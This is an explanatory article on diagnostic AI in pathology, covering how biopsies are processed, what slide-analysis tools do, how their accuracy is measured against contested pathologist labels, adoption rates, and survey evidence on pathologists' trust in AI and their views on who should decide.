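# Pathologists' scepticism about diagnostic AI and the unsettled question of how they should supervise it

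## How a tissue diagnosis is made and where AI enters

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from samples of the body. When a surgeon cuts out a lump or a urologist takes a needle biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope and writes a report naming any disease found. For many cancers, other doctors treat that report as the definitive diagnosis. Over the past decade or so, companies and universities have built AI that analyses digital scans of the same tissue, and some of it is now on sale. Many pathologists are interested in it but reluctant to let it make any decisions. Following one biopsy through the laboratory is the easiest way to see what those decisions would be.

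### One biopsy, from needle to report

A man whose blood test suggests prostate cancer may have a biopsy, in which a urologist passes a hollow needle into his prostate about a dozen times and draws out cores of tissue, each roughly a millimetre across. The cores go straight into formalin, which stops them decaying and firms them up. In the laboratory, a machine replaces the water in the tissue with paraffin wax. A technician sets the cores in a wax block, shaves off sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and lays them on glass slides. Tissue that thin is almost colourless, so the technician stains it with haematoxylin, which turns the cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Pathologists call this pair of stains H&E. *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (El-Khoury and Zaatari, 2025) dates haematoxylin staining to 1865, paraffin embedding to 1869 and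 formalin fixation to 1893.

The pathologist then scans the slides at low magnification for crowded or misshapen glands and examines their nuclei at higher magnification. If there is cancer, the pathologist grades it. For prostate cancer, this is done with the Gleason system, which scores how far the tumour has lost the architecture of normal glands. The grade strongly influences whether the man has surgery, radiotherapy or just regular checks.

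Sometimes the H&E slide is inconclusive. Six odd-looking glands in one prostate core, for example, might be a small cancer or a harmless mimic. The pathologist can then order immunohistochemistry, in which the laboratory uses antibodies that stick to a chosen protein and mark it with a coloured deposit. Cancerous prostate glands lose the outer layer of basal cells that harmless glands have, so a stain for basal cells often settles the question. If it doesn't, the pathologist shows the slide to a colleague or sends it to a specialist elsewhere. The last step is sign-out, when a named pathologist approves the report and takes responsibility for it.

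Much of this work depends on more than the image. A core that turns out to hold only muscle cannot rule out cancer, so the right report is "inadequate, repeat the biopsy", not "benign". Earlier radiotherapy can make harmless glands look malignant, and a pathologist who hasn't read the patient's history will not know about it. A lung biopsy may yield so little tissue that every extra stain uses up material needed for the genetic tests that guide the choice of drug. The Royal College of Pathologists, the British professional body, argued in its *House of Lords Science & Technology Committee consultation* (2026) that working extra data into a full diagnostic report "requires a human expert". The College speaks for the people whose jobs are in question, so this is a position rather than a finding, and developers are already building models that take in clinical records and genetic data along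 with the slide. But the College's claim roughly fits the tools now on sale, most of which analyse only the image.

Cytology is the branch of pathology that examines loose cells instead of slices of tissue. For a Pap smear, a clinician brushes cells from the cervix and the laboratory spreads them on a slide. The tissue's architecture is lost, so the reader has to judge single cells and small clumps, and only a few among many thousands may be abnormal. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory professional trained for this work, usually searches the slides first, marks whatever looks suspicious and passes those slides to a pathologist. In the United States, a cytotechnologist may report a Pap smear as negative without any pathologist seeing it. Pathology has therefore long had one arrangement in which a trained person examines the slides and the responsible doctor never sees most of the normal ones.

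### The whole-slide image

AI models work on numbers, so a glass slide must first be scanned into a whole-slide image, a high-resolution digital image of the entire slide. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026) describes how a scanner photographs thousands of small fields through a 20× or 40× objective and software stitches them together. A typical slide scanned at 20× takes up one to two gigabytes. The file holds copies at several magnifications so that a pathologist can zoom in and out on a monitor.

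An image of several billion pixels is too big for most models to process at once, so developers cut it into small patches, run the model on each, and combine the results into one answer for the slide. A patch detailed enough to show the nuclei covers too little tissue to show how the glands are arranged, and pathologists use both. Wang and Odabachian mention designs that work at several scales at once to avoid this problem.

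Scans also differ between laboratories in section thickness, stain shade and make of scanner. Pathologists barely notice these differences, but a model trained on one hospital's slides may do worse on another's. Researchers call this mismatch domain shift.

The laboratory must still carry out all the earlier steps to make a glass slide before scanning it. For a department that is content with its microscopes, digitisation is an added cost, and the department cannot use AI until someone pays for it to digitise its slides.

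### What the tools do

Detection tools look for cancer and mark where they found it. Paige Prostate Detect, an American product, does this for prostate biopsies. Others search lymph nodes for cancer that has spread, which the Royal College of Pathologists singles out as slow and laborious work for people. Grading tools also assign a grade, such as a Gleason grade. El-Khoury and Zaatari cite a study in which a grading model was right 70% of the time and experienced pathologists 61%. Grading is so hard, even for experienced pathologists, that "right" can only mean agreement with a more trusted opinion.

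Counting is more tedious and perhaps better suited to a machine. Pathologists differ in their estimates of how many cells are dividing, or what share of tumour cells stain for Ki-67, a protein that marks growth. In a study of 90 pathologists that El-Khoury and Zaatari describe, a model called UV-Net made Ki-67 scores in breast cancer more accurate and more consistent, and cut the median time by 11.9%.

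A fourth group of tools predicts molecular changes from the ordinary H&E slide. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for testing one such model, EAGLE, which predicts whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Oncologists need to know this before choosing a drug. Three institutions have run EAGLE as a silent trial, in which the model processes live cases but no clinician sees its output and no patient's care changes. MSIntuit, from the French-American company Owkin, picks out bowel cancers that may have a particular DNA-repair fault so that the laboratory can confirm it with another test.

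These predictions are harder for pathologists to check than detected cancers. If a tool labels a cluster of glands as cancer, a pathologist can look at the glands and disagree. But if it predicts an EGFR mutation, usually nothing visible on the slide would confirm or refute the prediction. Checking it requires a second laboratory test, and part of the tool's appeal was that it might make such a test unnecessary.

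Finally, some general models answer questions. PathChat takes an image and a typed question, then suggests possible diagnoses and which stains to order next. Wang and Odabachian report that it did well on multiple-choice diagnostic questions, but they warn that such systems can give plausible answers that are wrong. Multiple-choice questions also provide a shortlist of answers, which pathologists have to draw up themselves in a real case.

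Apart from the last ones mentioned, the tools have narrow uses. No single tool yet helps with every element of a breast pathology report, according to a review of the new edition of the world standard for naming breast tumours, *World Health Organization classification of tumours of the breast 6th edition 2026*.

### How a model learns

Most products on sale were built with supervised learning. Pathologists label thousands of slides, sometimes outlining each tumour by hand and sometimes only recording that a slide contains cancer. The developer gives the model a labelled image, the model guesses the label, and a training program measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next guess slightly more accurate. After many rounds, the model has learned to imitate the pathologists' labelling and can apply it to new slides. In the essay *Artificial intelligence in pathology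 research*, the Glasgow histopathologist Le Quesne (2026) identifies two drawbacks besides the tedium of labelling. The model may pick up the experts' bad habits, and it is limited to the task they set, even when the image contains more information than a Gleason grade can express.

Developers first train foundation models on unlabelled images. In this self-supervised learning, the model solves puzzles whose answers are already in the image, such as filling in a hidden part of a patch or recognising that two differently cropped and tinted patches came from the same spot. To do this well across millions of images, it has to learn the recurring forms of tissue. The developer then adapts it to a particular job with far fewer labelled examples, and the labels can be a measured mutation or how long the patient lived, rather than anyone's opinion. Le Quesne thinks the era of supervised learning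 may already be ending and calls outcome prediction by such models "vastly more accurate" than grading by people. That is a sweeping claim for a short opinion piece, and it does not help with the most common question in the laboratory, whether the tissue is cancerous, because the label for that is still usually a pathologist's judgement.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Four measures recur in the evidence on these tools. In an invented example, an AI reads 1,000 slides, of which 100 contain cancer according to the reference standard, the result against which researchers judge a test.

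| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the slide | 95 | 90 | 185 |
| AI does not flag it | 5 | 810 | 815 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the AI flags (95 of 100, or 95%). Specificity is the share of cancer-free slides that it does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged slides that are free of cancer (810 of 815, or 99.4%). This figure matters most to anyone thinking of letting an AI clear slides that no person will read.

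Negative predictive value is also the easiest measure to misread, because it depends on how common cancer is among the slides. If the same AI, with the same sensitivity and specificity, reads 1,000 slides of which 500 contain cancer, it misses 25 cancers and correctly passes 450 slides, so the negative predictive value drops to 94.7%. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Time for Pathology AI* that researchers often include extra cancers in their test sets, and that predictive values from such sets may not hold in routine practice.

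Kappa measures agreement between two readers after taking out what they would reach by luck. In the table the AI and the reference standard agree on 905 slides of 1,000, or 90.5%. But two readers who flagged slides at random, one flagging 18.5% of them and the other 10%, would agree 75.2% of the time anyway. Kappa is the part of the remaining gap that the real readers closed:

(0.905 − 0.752) ÷ (1 − 0.752) = 0.62

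A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is useful because raw agreement can be high even when software detects nothing. On these slides, software that never flagged anything would agree with the reference standard 90% of the time and have a negative predictive value of 90%, but its kappa and sensitivity would both be zero. For grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats being one grade apart as a smaller disagreement than being three apart.

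### How much of this is in use

In the United States, most practices still diagnose from glass slides. The College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026) reports a survey of 378 practice leaders in which 26% said their practice digitises slides. Of those practices, 57% use the scans for primary diagnosis, or about 15% of all practices surveyed. The College's *2024 Practice Characteristics Survey Report* had put digitisation at 28%, up from 20% in 2022, so either growth has stalled or the two surveys reached somewhat different practices. Lagemann, Christensen and Corbett (2026), in *Digital Pathology 2026*, a market report from the research firm KLAS, similarly estimate that fewer than 15% of US healthcare organisations have chosen a digital pathology vendor, and they describe the country as behind its counterparts abroad.

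Adoption of digital pathology varies widely. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre, is "practically 100 percent digital", its head of digital pathology operations said in CAP TODAY's *Digital pathology leaders on momentum and AI* (2025). But the trade magazine CLP reports that average adoption is below half among organisations that handle more than 25,000 cases a year and have begun to convert. In Britain, the National Pathology Imaging Co-operative links 18 sites and scans around 150,000 slides a month, according to Allerton's *Digital Technology Is Ready. Are We?* (2026). The Royal College of Pathologists describes NHS use as growing but very uneven.

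Comparable figures for AI use are harder to find. A practice that does not digitise its slides cannot run slide-reading AI in-house, so at most roughly a quarter of those in the American survey could do so, and actual use must be lower. Campanella and colleagues call clinical adoption limited and note that the few tools with US clearance address a small number of narrow tasks. British reviewers found 26 approved image-analysis products, mostly for breast and prostate. At the CAP TODAY discussion, the same Memorial Sloan Kettering director expected laboratories to start with AI for the steps before and after diagnosis, partly because the risk there is low.

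Lack of money and caution both seem to hold laboratories back. Most American practices are not scanning slides at all, and the Royal College of Pathologists, which names lack of investment as a key barrier, puts the cost of fully digitising NHS pathology at £200–300 million over five years. Allerton quotes Aleksandra Zuraw, at a European congress on digital pathology, as saying that "the deeper barrier is hesitation, not hardware", which looks too strong as a claim about the whole field. But money explains less in a laboratory that already has scanners, where the uncertainties Zuraw listed still apply, including what is safe to switch on and who is responsible when it goes wrong.

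That leaves the questions of why pathologists hesitate, how much of the hesitation is really distrust, and what supervising such a tool would involve. Nearly everyone agrees that a pathologist should oversee the AI, but the same program can run after the pathologist has formed a view, on screen during the reading, only on request, beforehand to sort the queue, or in place of any human reading for slides it classifies as negative. The pathologist would have to do something different to oversee it in each case, and it is not obvious what the pathologist would still do when no human reads the slide.

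## Pathology as the reference standard, and the caution that follows

One explanation for pathologists' hesitation is that nobody routinely checks their diagnoses. When a radiologist marks a mammogram as suspicious, the woman has a biopsy, and the pathologist will usually find out if the radiologist was wrong. But when the pathologist reports "invasive carcinoma", the surgeon plans an operation and the oncologist chooses drugs without re-examining the tissue. A false positive on a mammogram leads to a needle biopsy, while one on the biopsy may lead to the loss of a breast. On this view, an AI that reads biopsies has to be better than one that reads mammograms, and pathologists are sensible to insist on it.

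Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) make most of this argument in *A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system*, when they introduce their survey of 224 Chinese pathologists. They write that pathologists are "likely more sensitive to AI-related misdiagnosis risks" than radiologists because their diagnosis is the gold standard for many cancers and directly affects treatment. They don't test this claim, since they surveyed no radiologists, and they cite no evidence that the gold-standard role makes pathologists careful. They also omit the step about later checks, which the argument needs because errors that were routinely caught would not call for special care. To illustrate the difference between the specialties, they note that radiology had 76% of the AI devices on the US regulator's list in December 2024 and pathology under 0.5%.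 But radiologists had been working from digital images for years and most pathologists had not, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference in attitudes.

Some later checks exist. When a surgeon removes a tumour, a pathologist examines it, and if it contains no cancer, somebody will go back to the biopsy, though by then the patient has had the operation. Some hospitals re-read biopsies before surgery. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* (2023), a paper on a new imaging method, cites one such review in which pathologists disagreed with the original report in 403 of 4,950 breast biopsies, or about 8%. Re-reading is useful, but the second reader is another pathologist applying the same criteria, so a mistake that both are inclined to make will go undetected.

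The argument is also weaker for missed cancers than for false alarms. A woman whose tumour is overlooked goes home with no further test, whether the mistake was a radiologist's or a pathologist's. A benign biopsy probably reassures everyone more than a clear scan, because it seems to settle a suspicion that somebody already had. But the harm peculiar to pathology is mainly treatment that the patient did not need.

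### How far pathologists agree

A reference standard should at least give much the same answer whoever reads it. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, checked this with 240 breast biopsies. Three internationally recognised breast pathologists read every case independently, then met for four full days to settle their differences, and their agreed diagnosis became the reference standard. Then 115 practising pathologists from eight US states each read 60 of the cases, given only one H&E slide per case, the woman's age and the type of biopsy.

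The researchers sorted the diagnoses into four categories, ranging from harmless tissue to invasive cancer. The two in between are atypia, an abnormal growth that raises a woman's later risk of cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancerous cells fill the milk ducts but have not broken out of them.

| Panel's diagnosis | Readings | Same category | More serious category | Less serious category |
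|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 2,070 | 87% | 13% | n/a |
| Atypia | 2,070 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 2,097 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 663 | 96% | n/a | 4% |

Overall, the pathologists matched the panel 75.3% of the time. They were dependable on invasive cancer but matched the panel only about half the time on atypia. Even the panel's three experts had all given the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases before their meetings.

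Many pathologists thought the study unfair, and Titus (2015) collected their objections for CAP TODAY. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases, so atypia and DCIS made up 60% of the set. They also allowed only one slide per case, with no extra stains or consultation with colleagues, which is not how pathologists practise. The objection about case mix is right, and the researchers later addressed it by reweighting the results to match the biopsies American women have. According to Medical Xpress' *Pathologists often disagree on breast biopsy results when diagnosing DCIS* (2016), disagreement with the panel then dropped to about 8%. Results for the middle categories still looked poor, as the panel would have downgraded one in five DCIS diagnoses and half of the atypia diagnoses.

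The objection that pathologists can consult colleagues is only partly right. For every slide, Elmore et al. asked the pathologists whether they would have wanted a second opinion. They disagreed with the panel in 37% of the readings where they wanted one and 18% of those where they did not, so they had some sense of when they might be wrong. But they did not want one in 4,449 of the 6,900 readings, and those readings accounted for nearly half of all the disagreements. Asking for help only when in doubt would not have resolved them.

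Skin biopsies gave worse results. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), 187 pathologists read 48 slides each, and the researchers sorted their diagnoses into five classes, from ordinary moles to thicker invasive melanomas. The class guides how much skin the surgeon removes. Agreement with a three-expert panel was 92% for the most harmless class and 72% for the most serious, but 25%, 40% and 43% for the three in between. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 different diagnostic terms. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists unknowingly read the same cases again, and their diagnoses fell into the same class as before only 67% of the time.

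This set also contained many hard cases. The researchers estimated that a panel would uphold 82.8% of diagnoses in ordinary practice, where most such biopsies are plain moles. Elmore had begun the project after having a skin biopsy that received three different readings, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma.

So the gold standard is reliable at the two ends of the scale but not in the middle. Kenneth Bloom, a pathologist whom Titus interviewed, argued that this often doesn't matter, because a surgeon may remove the same lump whether the report calls it atypia or low-grade DCIS. That is a fair point about patients, but it is less help to someone testing an AI, who usually counts every mismatch as an error.

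### Marking a model against pathologists' labels

If pathologists disagree this much, they have good reason to want software that applies the same criteria to every slide. But the disagreement also makes the software hard to judge, because researchers usually get their ground truth from pathologists.

Suppose the pathologist labelling the prostate core for a test set decides that its six odd-looking glands are harmless and doesn't order the stain for basal cells. The glands are in fact a small cancer, and the model flags them. Nothing in the data shows that the model is right, so the researcher compares its answer with the label and records a false positive, which lowers the model's measured specificity.

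Over a whole test set, this can rank the less accurate model first. Suppose the correct answers are known for 100 cores. The labelling pathologist is right about 90 of them. Model A is right about 95, and its five mistakes are all on cores that the pathologist labelled correctly. Model B has learned to copy the pathologist, including the mistakes. It disagrees with the labels on only two cores, and is wrong about both.

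| | Right about the tissue | Agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling pathologist | 90 | 100 |
| Model A | 95 | 85 |
| Model B | 88 | 98 |

Researchers see only the right-hand column, so they would choose Model B, which is worse for patients. The labelling pathologist also scores 100 in that column by definition, so no model can score higher.

Several models have still done better than other pathologists on such a test, meaning that they matched the labels more closely. A model may even be more accurate than the pathologist who labelled its training slides, because random errors in the labels tend to cancel out over thousands of slides, although consistent errors do not. But a score against that pathologist's labels could never prove it. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (2024) gives this as a reason not to train and test a model on one pathologist's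 annotations.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses simple probability to work out a related problem. If the label is the majority verdict of a group of experts, and any one expert matches it with probability *p*, an expert who takes the test should score *p* on average. When *p* is 0.9, the expert has a 99% chance of getting at least 80 out of 100. When *p* is 0.6, the chance is about 1.6 in 100,000. Someone flipping a coin on a yes-or-no question gets about 50 in both cases, so on contested cases an expert scores only slightly better than chance, and a poor model can appear to be as good as an expert.

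The same researchers checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists were 95% accurate where the labellers agreed and 63% accurate where they had split three to two. On the split cases, the gap between radiologists and AI models almost disappeared. Reports that an AI "matches experts" are therefore of little use unless they include how much the experts agreed with one another.

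Changing the labels can also change the verdict on whether AI helps. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment outside pathology in which 51 people classified 50 medical images with and without AI. The AI's help looked clearly beneficial when answers were scored against the original labels, but much less so when they were scored against an independent radiologist's reading. Some of that drop may just reflect lost data, since the researchers excluded 23 images that the radiologist classed as ambiguous. On the remaining 27, though, the AI was exactly as accurate as someone who gave the more common answer every time.

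A good diagnosis also involves more than the final label. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a large American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools, all of which had scored well against expert labels. None met expectations in use. The tools had learned from labels that recorded experts' conclusions, and had learned nothing about how those experts deal with doubt. Pathologists made much the same complaint about the breast study, which required them to commit to a diagnosis from one slide.

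### Better sources of truth

Researchers have three main ways out of this circularity, and each helps with only some questions. The simplest is to ask more pathologists. A panel evens out individual quirks and is clearly better than one tired pathologist, but it may only replace one opinion with a more respected one. Elmore and colleagues acknowledged in the breast study that they had no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predicted patient outcomes any better than those of the pathologists it was judging. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* (2019) nevertheless used a three-expert consensus on 240 breast slides, apparently from the same research programme, as the ground truth for an AI model.

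Panels can also change their minds. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, gave ten deliberately difficult breast biopsies to 13 British and Irish experts and asked only whether atypia was present. Agreement rose from 64.1% to 77.2% after two meetings. In one case the vote went from 10–3 for atypia to 6–3 against, with fewer experts voting the second time. A model trained on the first vote would have learned the opposite answer for that case from one trained on the second. Some experts took a loss of the cells' normal orientation as a sign of atypia, while others took it as a sign that atypia was absent.

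Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, objects that a majority vote also hides that the case was borderline. Gitau works on bone marrow, where a myeloma diagnosis requires at least 10% of the cells to be plasma cells of one clone, and experts may differ over what counts as a plasma cell. One remedy is to keep the split in the label, so that a 10–3 vote goes into training as roughly 77% atypia. This label reflects the vote more accurately and trains the model to be less certain about such cases, but it doesn't show whether the ten or the three were right.

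Another option is to use a laboratory test that does not depend on a pathologist's reading of the H&E slide. DNA sequencing provides an excellent label for a model that predicts an EGFR mutation, and the model can be right where every pathologist would have been guessing. Extra stains can serve the same purpose for detection. CAMELYON16, a contest to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, used immunohistochemistry to verify its labels. El-Khoury and Zaatari report that the best algorithm had an area under the curve of 0.994, against an average of 0.810 for 11 pathologists. The area under the curve is the chance that an algorithm or pathologist rates a random slide with cancer as more suspicious than a random slide without it. The pathologists worked under time pressure, which favoured the software, but the contest could at least show whether the software was better.

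Laboratory tests are less useful in the ambiguous cases where pathologists most need help. Many harmless moles carry the same BRAF mutation as melanomas, so finding it does not show that a mole is malignant. Elmore and colleagues had to use panels of pathologists as the reference for skin diagnoses because no biological standard existed. Some molecular tests themselves depend on pathologists' judgement. *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers* describes gene-activity tests for breast cancer that researchers trained on pathologists' consensus scores. Those pathologists agreed 97.3% of the time on oestrogen receptors but 74.8% on tumour grade, so a grade test trained on their scores is affected by their disagreement.

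Le Quesne thinks that experts' labels hold models back, and he wants to go further by using patients' outcomes as the labels. He counts survival among the "definitive ground truths" that need no expert. A model trained this way might find patterns that no pathologist has named. Using outcomes is the most attractive answer to the circularity problem, because a model that predicts deaths better than pathologists' grades do has outperformed pathologists at something that matters. Le Quesne cites no studies for his claim that models already do this.

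Patient outcomes are a difficult reference standard because doctors act on the diagnosis. If a pathologist calls a mole melanoma, a surgeon cuts it out, and nobody will ever know whether it would have spread. If aggressive-looking tumours get stronger treatment and the treatment works, a model trained on survival may learn that those tumours are fairly safe. Its predictions would be accurate for patients who had the treatment, but it would be dangerous to use them to decide who could go without it. Researchers can adjust for treatment if they have good records, and trials that assign treatment at random help a lot, but few slide collections come with either. Survival also takes years to observe, and people die of other things. All ten of El Sheikh and colleagues' cases had benign follow-up, but this could not settle which of the women had atypia, because atypia is a sign of raised risk and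 most women who have it will not soon develop cancer.

Outcome labels therefore suit prognosis and the choice of treatment better than identifying what is on the slide. For identification, the best available standard is probably a panel with access to extra stains and some years of follow-up. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (2025) points out that this kind of evidence is expensive to collect, which is why developers often settle for expert opinion.

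### Whether pathologists are just conservative

Less charitable observers think pathologists talk about standards to hide a dislike of change. As evidence, they can point to the slow move away from the microscope. According to El-Khoury and Zaatari, James Bacus developed the first commercial slide scanner in 1994, yet more than thirty years later only about a quarter of American practices digitise their slides.

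Doubts about image quality explain little of the delay. *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology* (2020) pooled 24 studies and found that digital and glass readings agreed 98.3% of the time, disregarding differences of no clinical importance. Pathologists have some reason for caution about early and premalignant changes. *Lost in digitization* (2022) mentions a breast study in which digital readings of atypia matched the reference only 37% of the time. But glass readings matched only 48% of the time in Elmore and colleagues' study, so most of the difficulty seems to come from diagnosing atypia rather than from using a screen.

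Money is a better explanation than conservatism. Radiologists who went digital could stop buying and storing film, whereas pathologists still need glass slides and save nothing comparable. American regulators also did not authorise a whole-slide imaging system for primary diagnosis until 2017. Departments that can afford to go digital still need useful software. Allerton (2026), in *Who Decides How AI Enters Pathology?*, interviewed Liron Pantanowitz, a former president of the Digital Pathology Association, who said that developers had built many tools for tasks that offer limited real-world benefit. A department might decline to use such tools without being conservative.

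Pathologists have also had reason to feel threatened. In 2016 Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel predicted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists, because both mainly interpret digitised images. Radiologists did, but most pathologists still examined glass slides. In *JAMA* the same year, Saurabh Jha and Eric Topol suggested that the two specialties might merge into a single specialty of "information specialists", who would manage what the software extracted from images and put it in clinical context. Neither has happened so far, but this is weak evidence against the forecasts because they depended on digital slides, which most laboratories still lack.

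Sociologists would expect a profession to resist such a prospect. Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for "jurisdiction", the recognised right to do a certain kind of work, and that they often hand routine tasks to subordinates while keeping the judgement for themselves. Pathologists who would let AI count cells but not make diagnoses fit this description. But they would also draw the line there if they cared only about patients, because a slightly wrong count usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis. Le Quesne, himself a pathologist, admits that pathologists have a "justifiable high degree of self-regard" after years of taxing training, and that nobody likes to think an algorithm could replace them. Still, he is fairly relaxed about machine errors and worries more that trainees will lose their skills. Surveys have asked pathologists whether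 they fear for their jobs, but such fear wouldn't make them wrong about bad labels.

Pathologists have adopted earlier inventions, which counts against the idea that they dislike change in general. Albert Coons and colleagues attached fluorescent dyes to antibodies in 1941, but the method needed fresh tissue and a special microscope, and the glow faded. In the 1960s researchers replaced the dyes with enzymes, which produced a lasting colour, and immunohistochemistry could then become routine. Molecular tests followed. Pathologists also seem willing, at least in principle, to give up some freedom of judgement. In the skin study, 98% said they would probably adopt a standard classification in place of their own varied terms.

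These precedents do not quite answer the charge, because they left pathologists in control. Pathologists order and interpret immunohistochemical stains, so the technique gave them more work. Molecular testing fits this explanation less well, because a machine produces a result that no one could have read from the slide, but pathologists could add that result to their reports without giving up anything they already did. An AI that diagnoses cancer from the H&E slide does the pathologist's central task. So although pathologists have accepted new kinds of evidence, it is much less clear whether they will accept a machine that reads the slide.

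## What surveys and interviews of pathologists found

Most pathologists who have answered surveys about AI favour it, but the surveys measured several different things, and a pathologist can favour AI and still distrust it. For example, a pathologist may welcome AI because it saves time but doubt its findings, or trust its findings but still want to make every diagnosis personally. Pathologists with either view may or may not worry about losing their jobs.

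### Who answered

Sarwar, Dent and colleagues (2019), in *Physician perspectives on integration of artificial intelligence into diagnostic pathology*, surveyed 487 pathologists and trainees, more than half of them in Canada, the United States and Britain. They first emailed pathologists at Canadian universities. Few replied, so they shared an open link through Twitter, conference talks and a neuropathology blog, and asked 95 professional associations to pass it on. Three agreed, including the Association for Pathology Informatics, whose members are presumably more enthusiastic about computers than most pathologists. About 70% of the respondents worked in academic departments. Almost no laboratory used AI routinely at the time, so the survey is best treated as a baseline.

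*Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Within Dermatopathology* (Polesie, McKee and colleagues, 2020) reports a spring 2020 survey of 718 pathologists who read skin slides. Most of them probably found the questionnaire through a closed Facebook group where about 15,000 members discuss skin cases. *Perception of Pathologists in Poland of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Ahmed, Brychcy and colleagues, 2023) reports a summer 2022 survey of 68 pathologists, reached through two mailing lists in Poznan. Ye and colleagues recruited their 224 Chinese pathologists in August 2024, starting with a network of hospitals that study cervical cancer and asking people to pass the questionnaire on.

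| Survey | Approval | Trust in the output | Who should decide | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarwar and colleagues | Nearly 75% interested or excited | 24.8% unconcerned about AI errors | 48.3% mainly the human, 25.3% both equally, 20.3% mainly the AI | 19.7% concerned or extremely concerned about displacement |
| Polesie and colleagues | 72.3% think AI will improve their field | No comparable question | No comparable question | 6.0% expect AI to replace pathologists |
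| Ahmed and colleagues | Most think it would save time and money | Median 7 out of 10 | About 92% would follow the doctor over the AI | Most do not expect AI to replace them |
| Ye and colleagues | Over 80% support clinical use | 54.5% trust it, 43.8% unsure, 1.7% distrust it | 79.5% want decision support only | 16.5% expect AI to replace pathologists' diagnoses completely |

None of these samples was random, and none of the researchers could say how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. The 84.7% response rate that Polesie and colleagues report is the share of eligible people who finished the questionnaire after starting it. People who answer 39 questions about AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't, which would inflate approval. But some may have answered because they were alarmed, and Sarwar and colleagues admit that they could not measure the bias in either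 direction.

### Approval and trust

Some of the approval comes from how researchers asked their questions. Sarwar and colleagues asked whether people would support AI in their practice if it gave them more time for research, and 93.3% said yes. Most academics want more research time, so the question invited agreement. Ye and colleagues gave respondents a short introduction to AI's functions, strengths and weaknesses just before asking for their opinions. Over 80% then supported using it for diagnosis, but only 55.8% disagreed with the statement that it "should not be used in the field of pathology". At least about a quarter of the sample therefore supported AI for diagnosis without rejecting that statement. They may have misread the negative wording, or their support may not have been very firm.

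Even so, approval is too high in too many countries for wording to explain all of it. Approval also varies with the task in ways that make sense. In the skin survey, 79.2% saw strong or very strong potential in AI that finds dividing cells, and 62.1% in AI that suggests where a tumour's margins lie. For AI that suggests a diagnosis, the figures were 42.6% for skin tumours and 23.0% for inflammatory skin diseases, where the pathologist depends heavily on how the rash looked on the patient.

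Trust is lower, and people seem to mean different things by it. Of the 122 Chinese pathologists who said they trusted AI's results, 113 gave its speed as a reason and the same number gave their reduced workload. Both are good reasons to want an AI, but neither is evidence that its results are correct. Of the whole sample, 54.5% trusted AI and 82.1% worried that it could lead to diagnostic errors, so at least 36.6% did both.

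Only 10.0% of Sarwar and colleagues' respondents thought AI would make fewer errors than people, but 53.0% thought that people and AI working together would make fewer errors in reports. These answers can be reconciled if the pathologist and the AI each catch some of the other's mistakes. That is a reasonable hope, although a survey can't show whether pathologists would catch the AI's mistakes.

Most of these people are therefore better described as unconvinced than distrustful. Only four of the 224 Chinese pathologists chose "distrust". A few of the 98 who said they were unsure may have been sceptics too polite to say so, but 70 of them explained that they had no personal experience of AI and did not know how accurate it was. Good evidence or a chance to use the product could change their minds.

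### Letting AI decide

Pathologists are most reluctant about AI when asked who should make the diagnosis, but how reluctant they appear depends a good deal on the options they are given. In Ye and colleagues' 2024 survey, 79.5% said that AI should support pathologists' decisions rather than replace them. Sarwar and colleagues' 2019 survey offered more of a scale, and only 48.3% wanted diagnosis to remain mainly human. A quarter wanted to share it equally with an algorithm, and a fifth were willing to let AI take the dominant role. Someone who wanted an equal share in 2019 might well have chosen "decision support" in 2024, so the difference between the surveys doesn't show that opinion hardened.

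The answers about disagreement show the same problem. The Polish researchers asked pathologists whose opinion they would follow if the AI's diagnosis differed from their own, and about 92% chose the doctor's. Ye and colleagues let people say that they would take note of the AI's result and re-examine the case, as a careful pathologist does when a colleague disagrees, and 83.9% chose that. Many of the Polish pathologists might have picked the same answer if it had been available, and their median trust score of 7 out of 10 doesn't suggest that they would ignore the AI.

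One reason for pathologists to keep the decision is that they expect to be blamed for errors. In Sarwar and colleagues' survey, 50.2% held the pathologist mainly responsible for an error made with AI's help, 43.7% held the pathologist and the vendor equally responsible, and 6.1% blamed mainly the vendor. Among the Chinese respondents, 46.4% named the pathologist, 36.2% the developer and 12.5% the hospital. These opinions may not be well informed, since only 40.6% of the Chinese pathologists said they knew about the legal and ethical issues surrounding medical AI.

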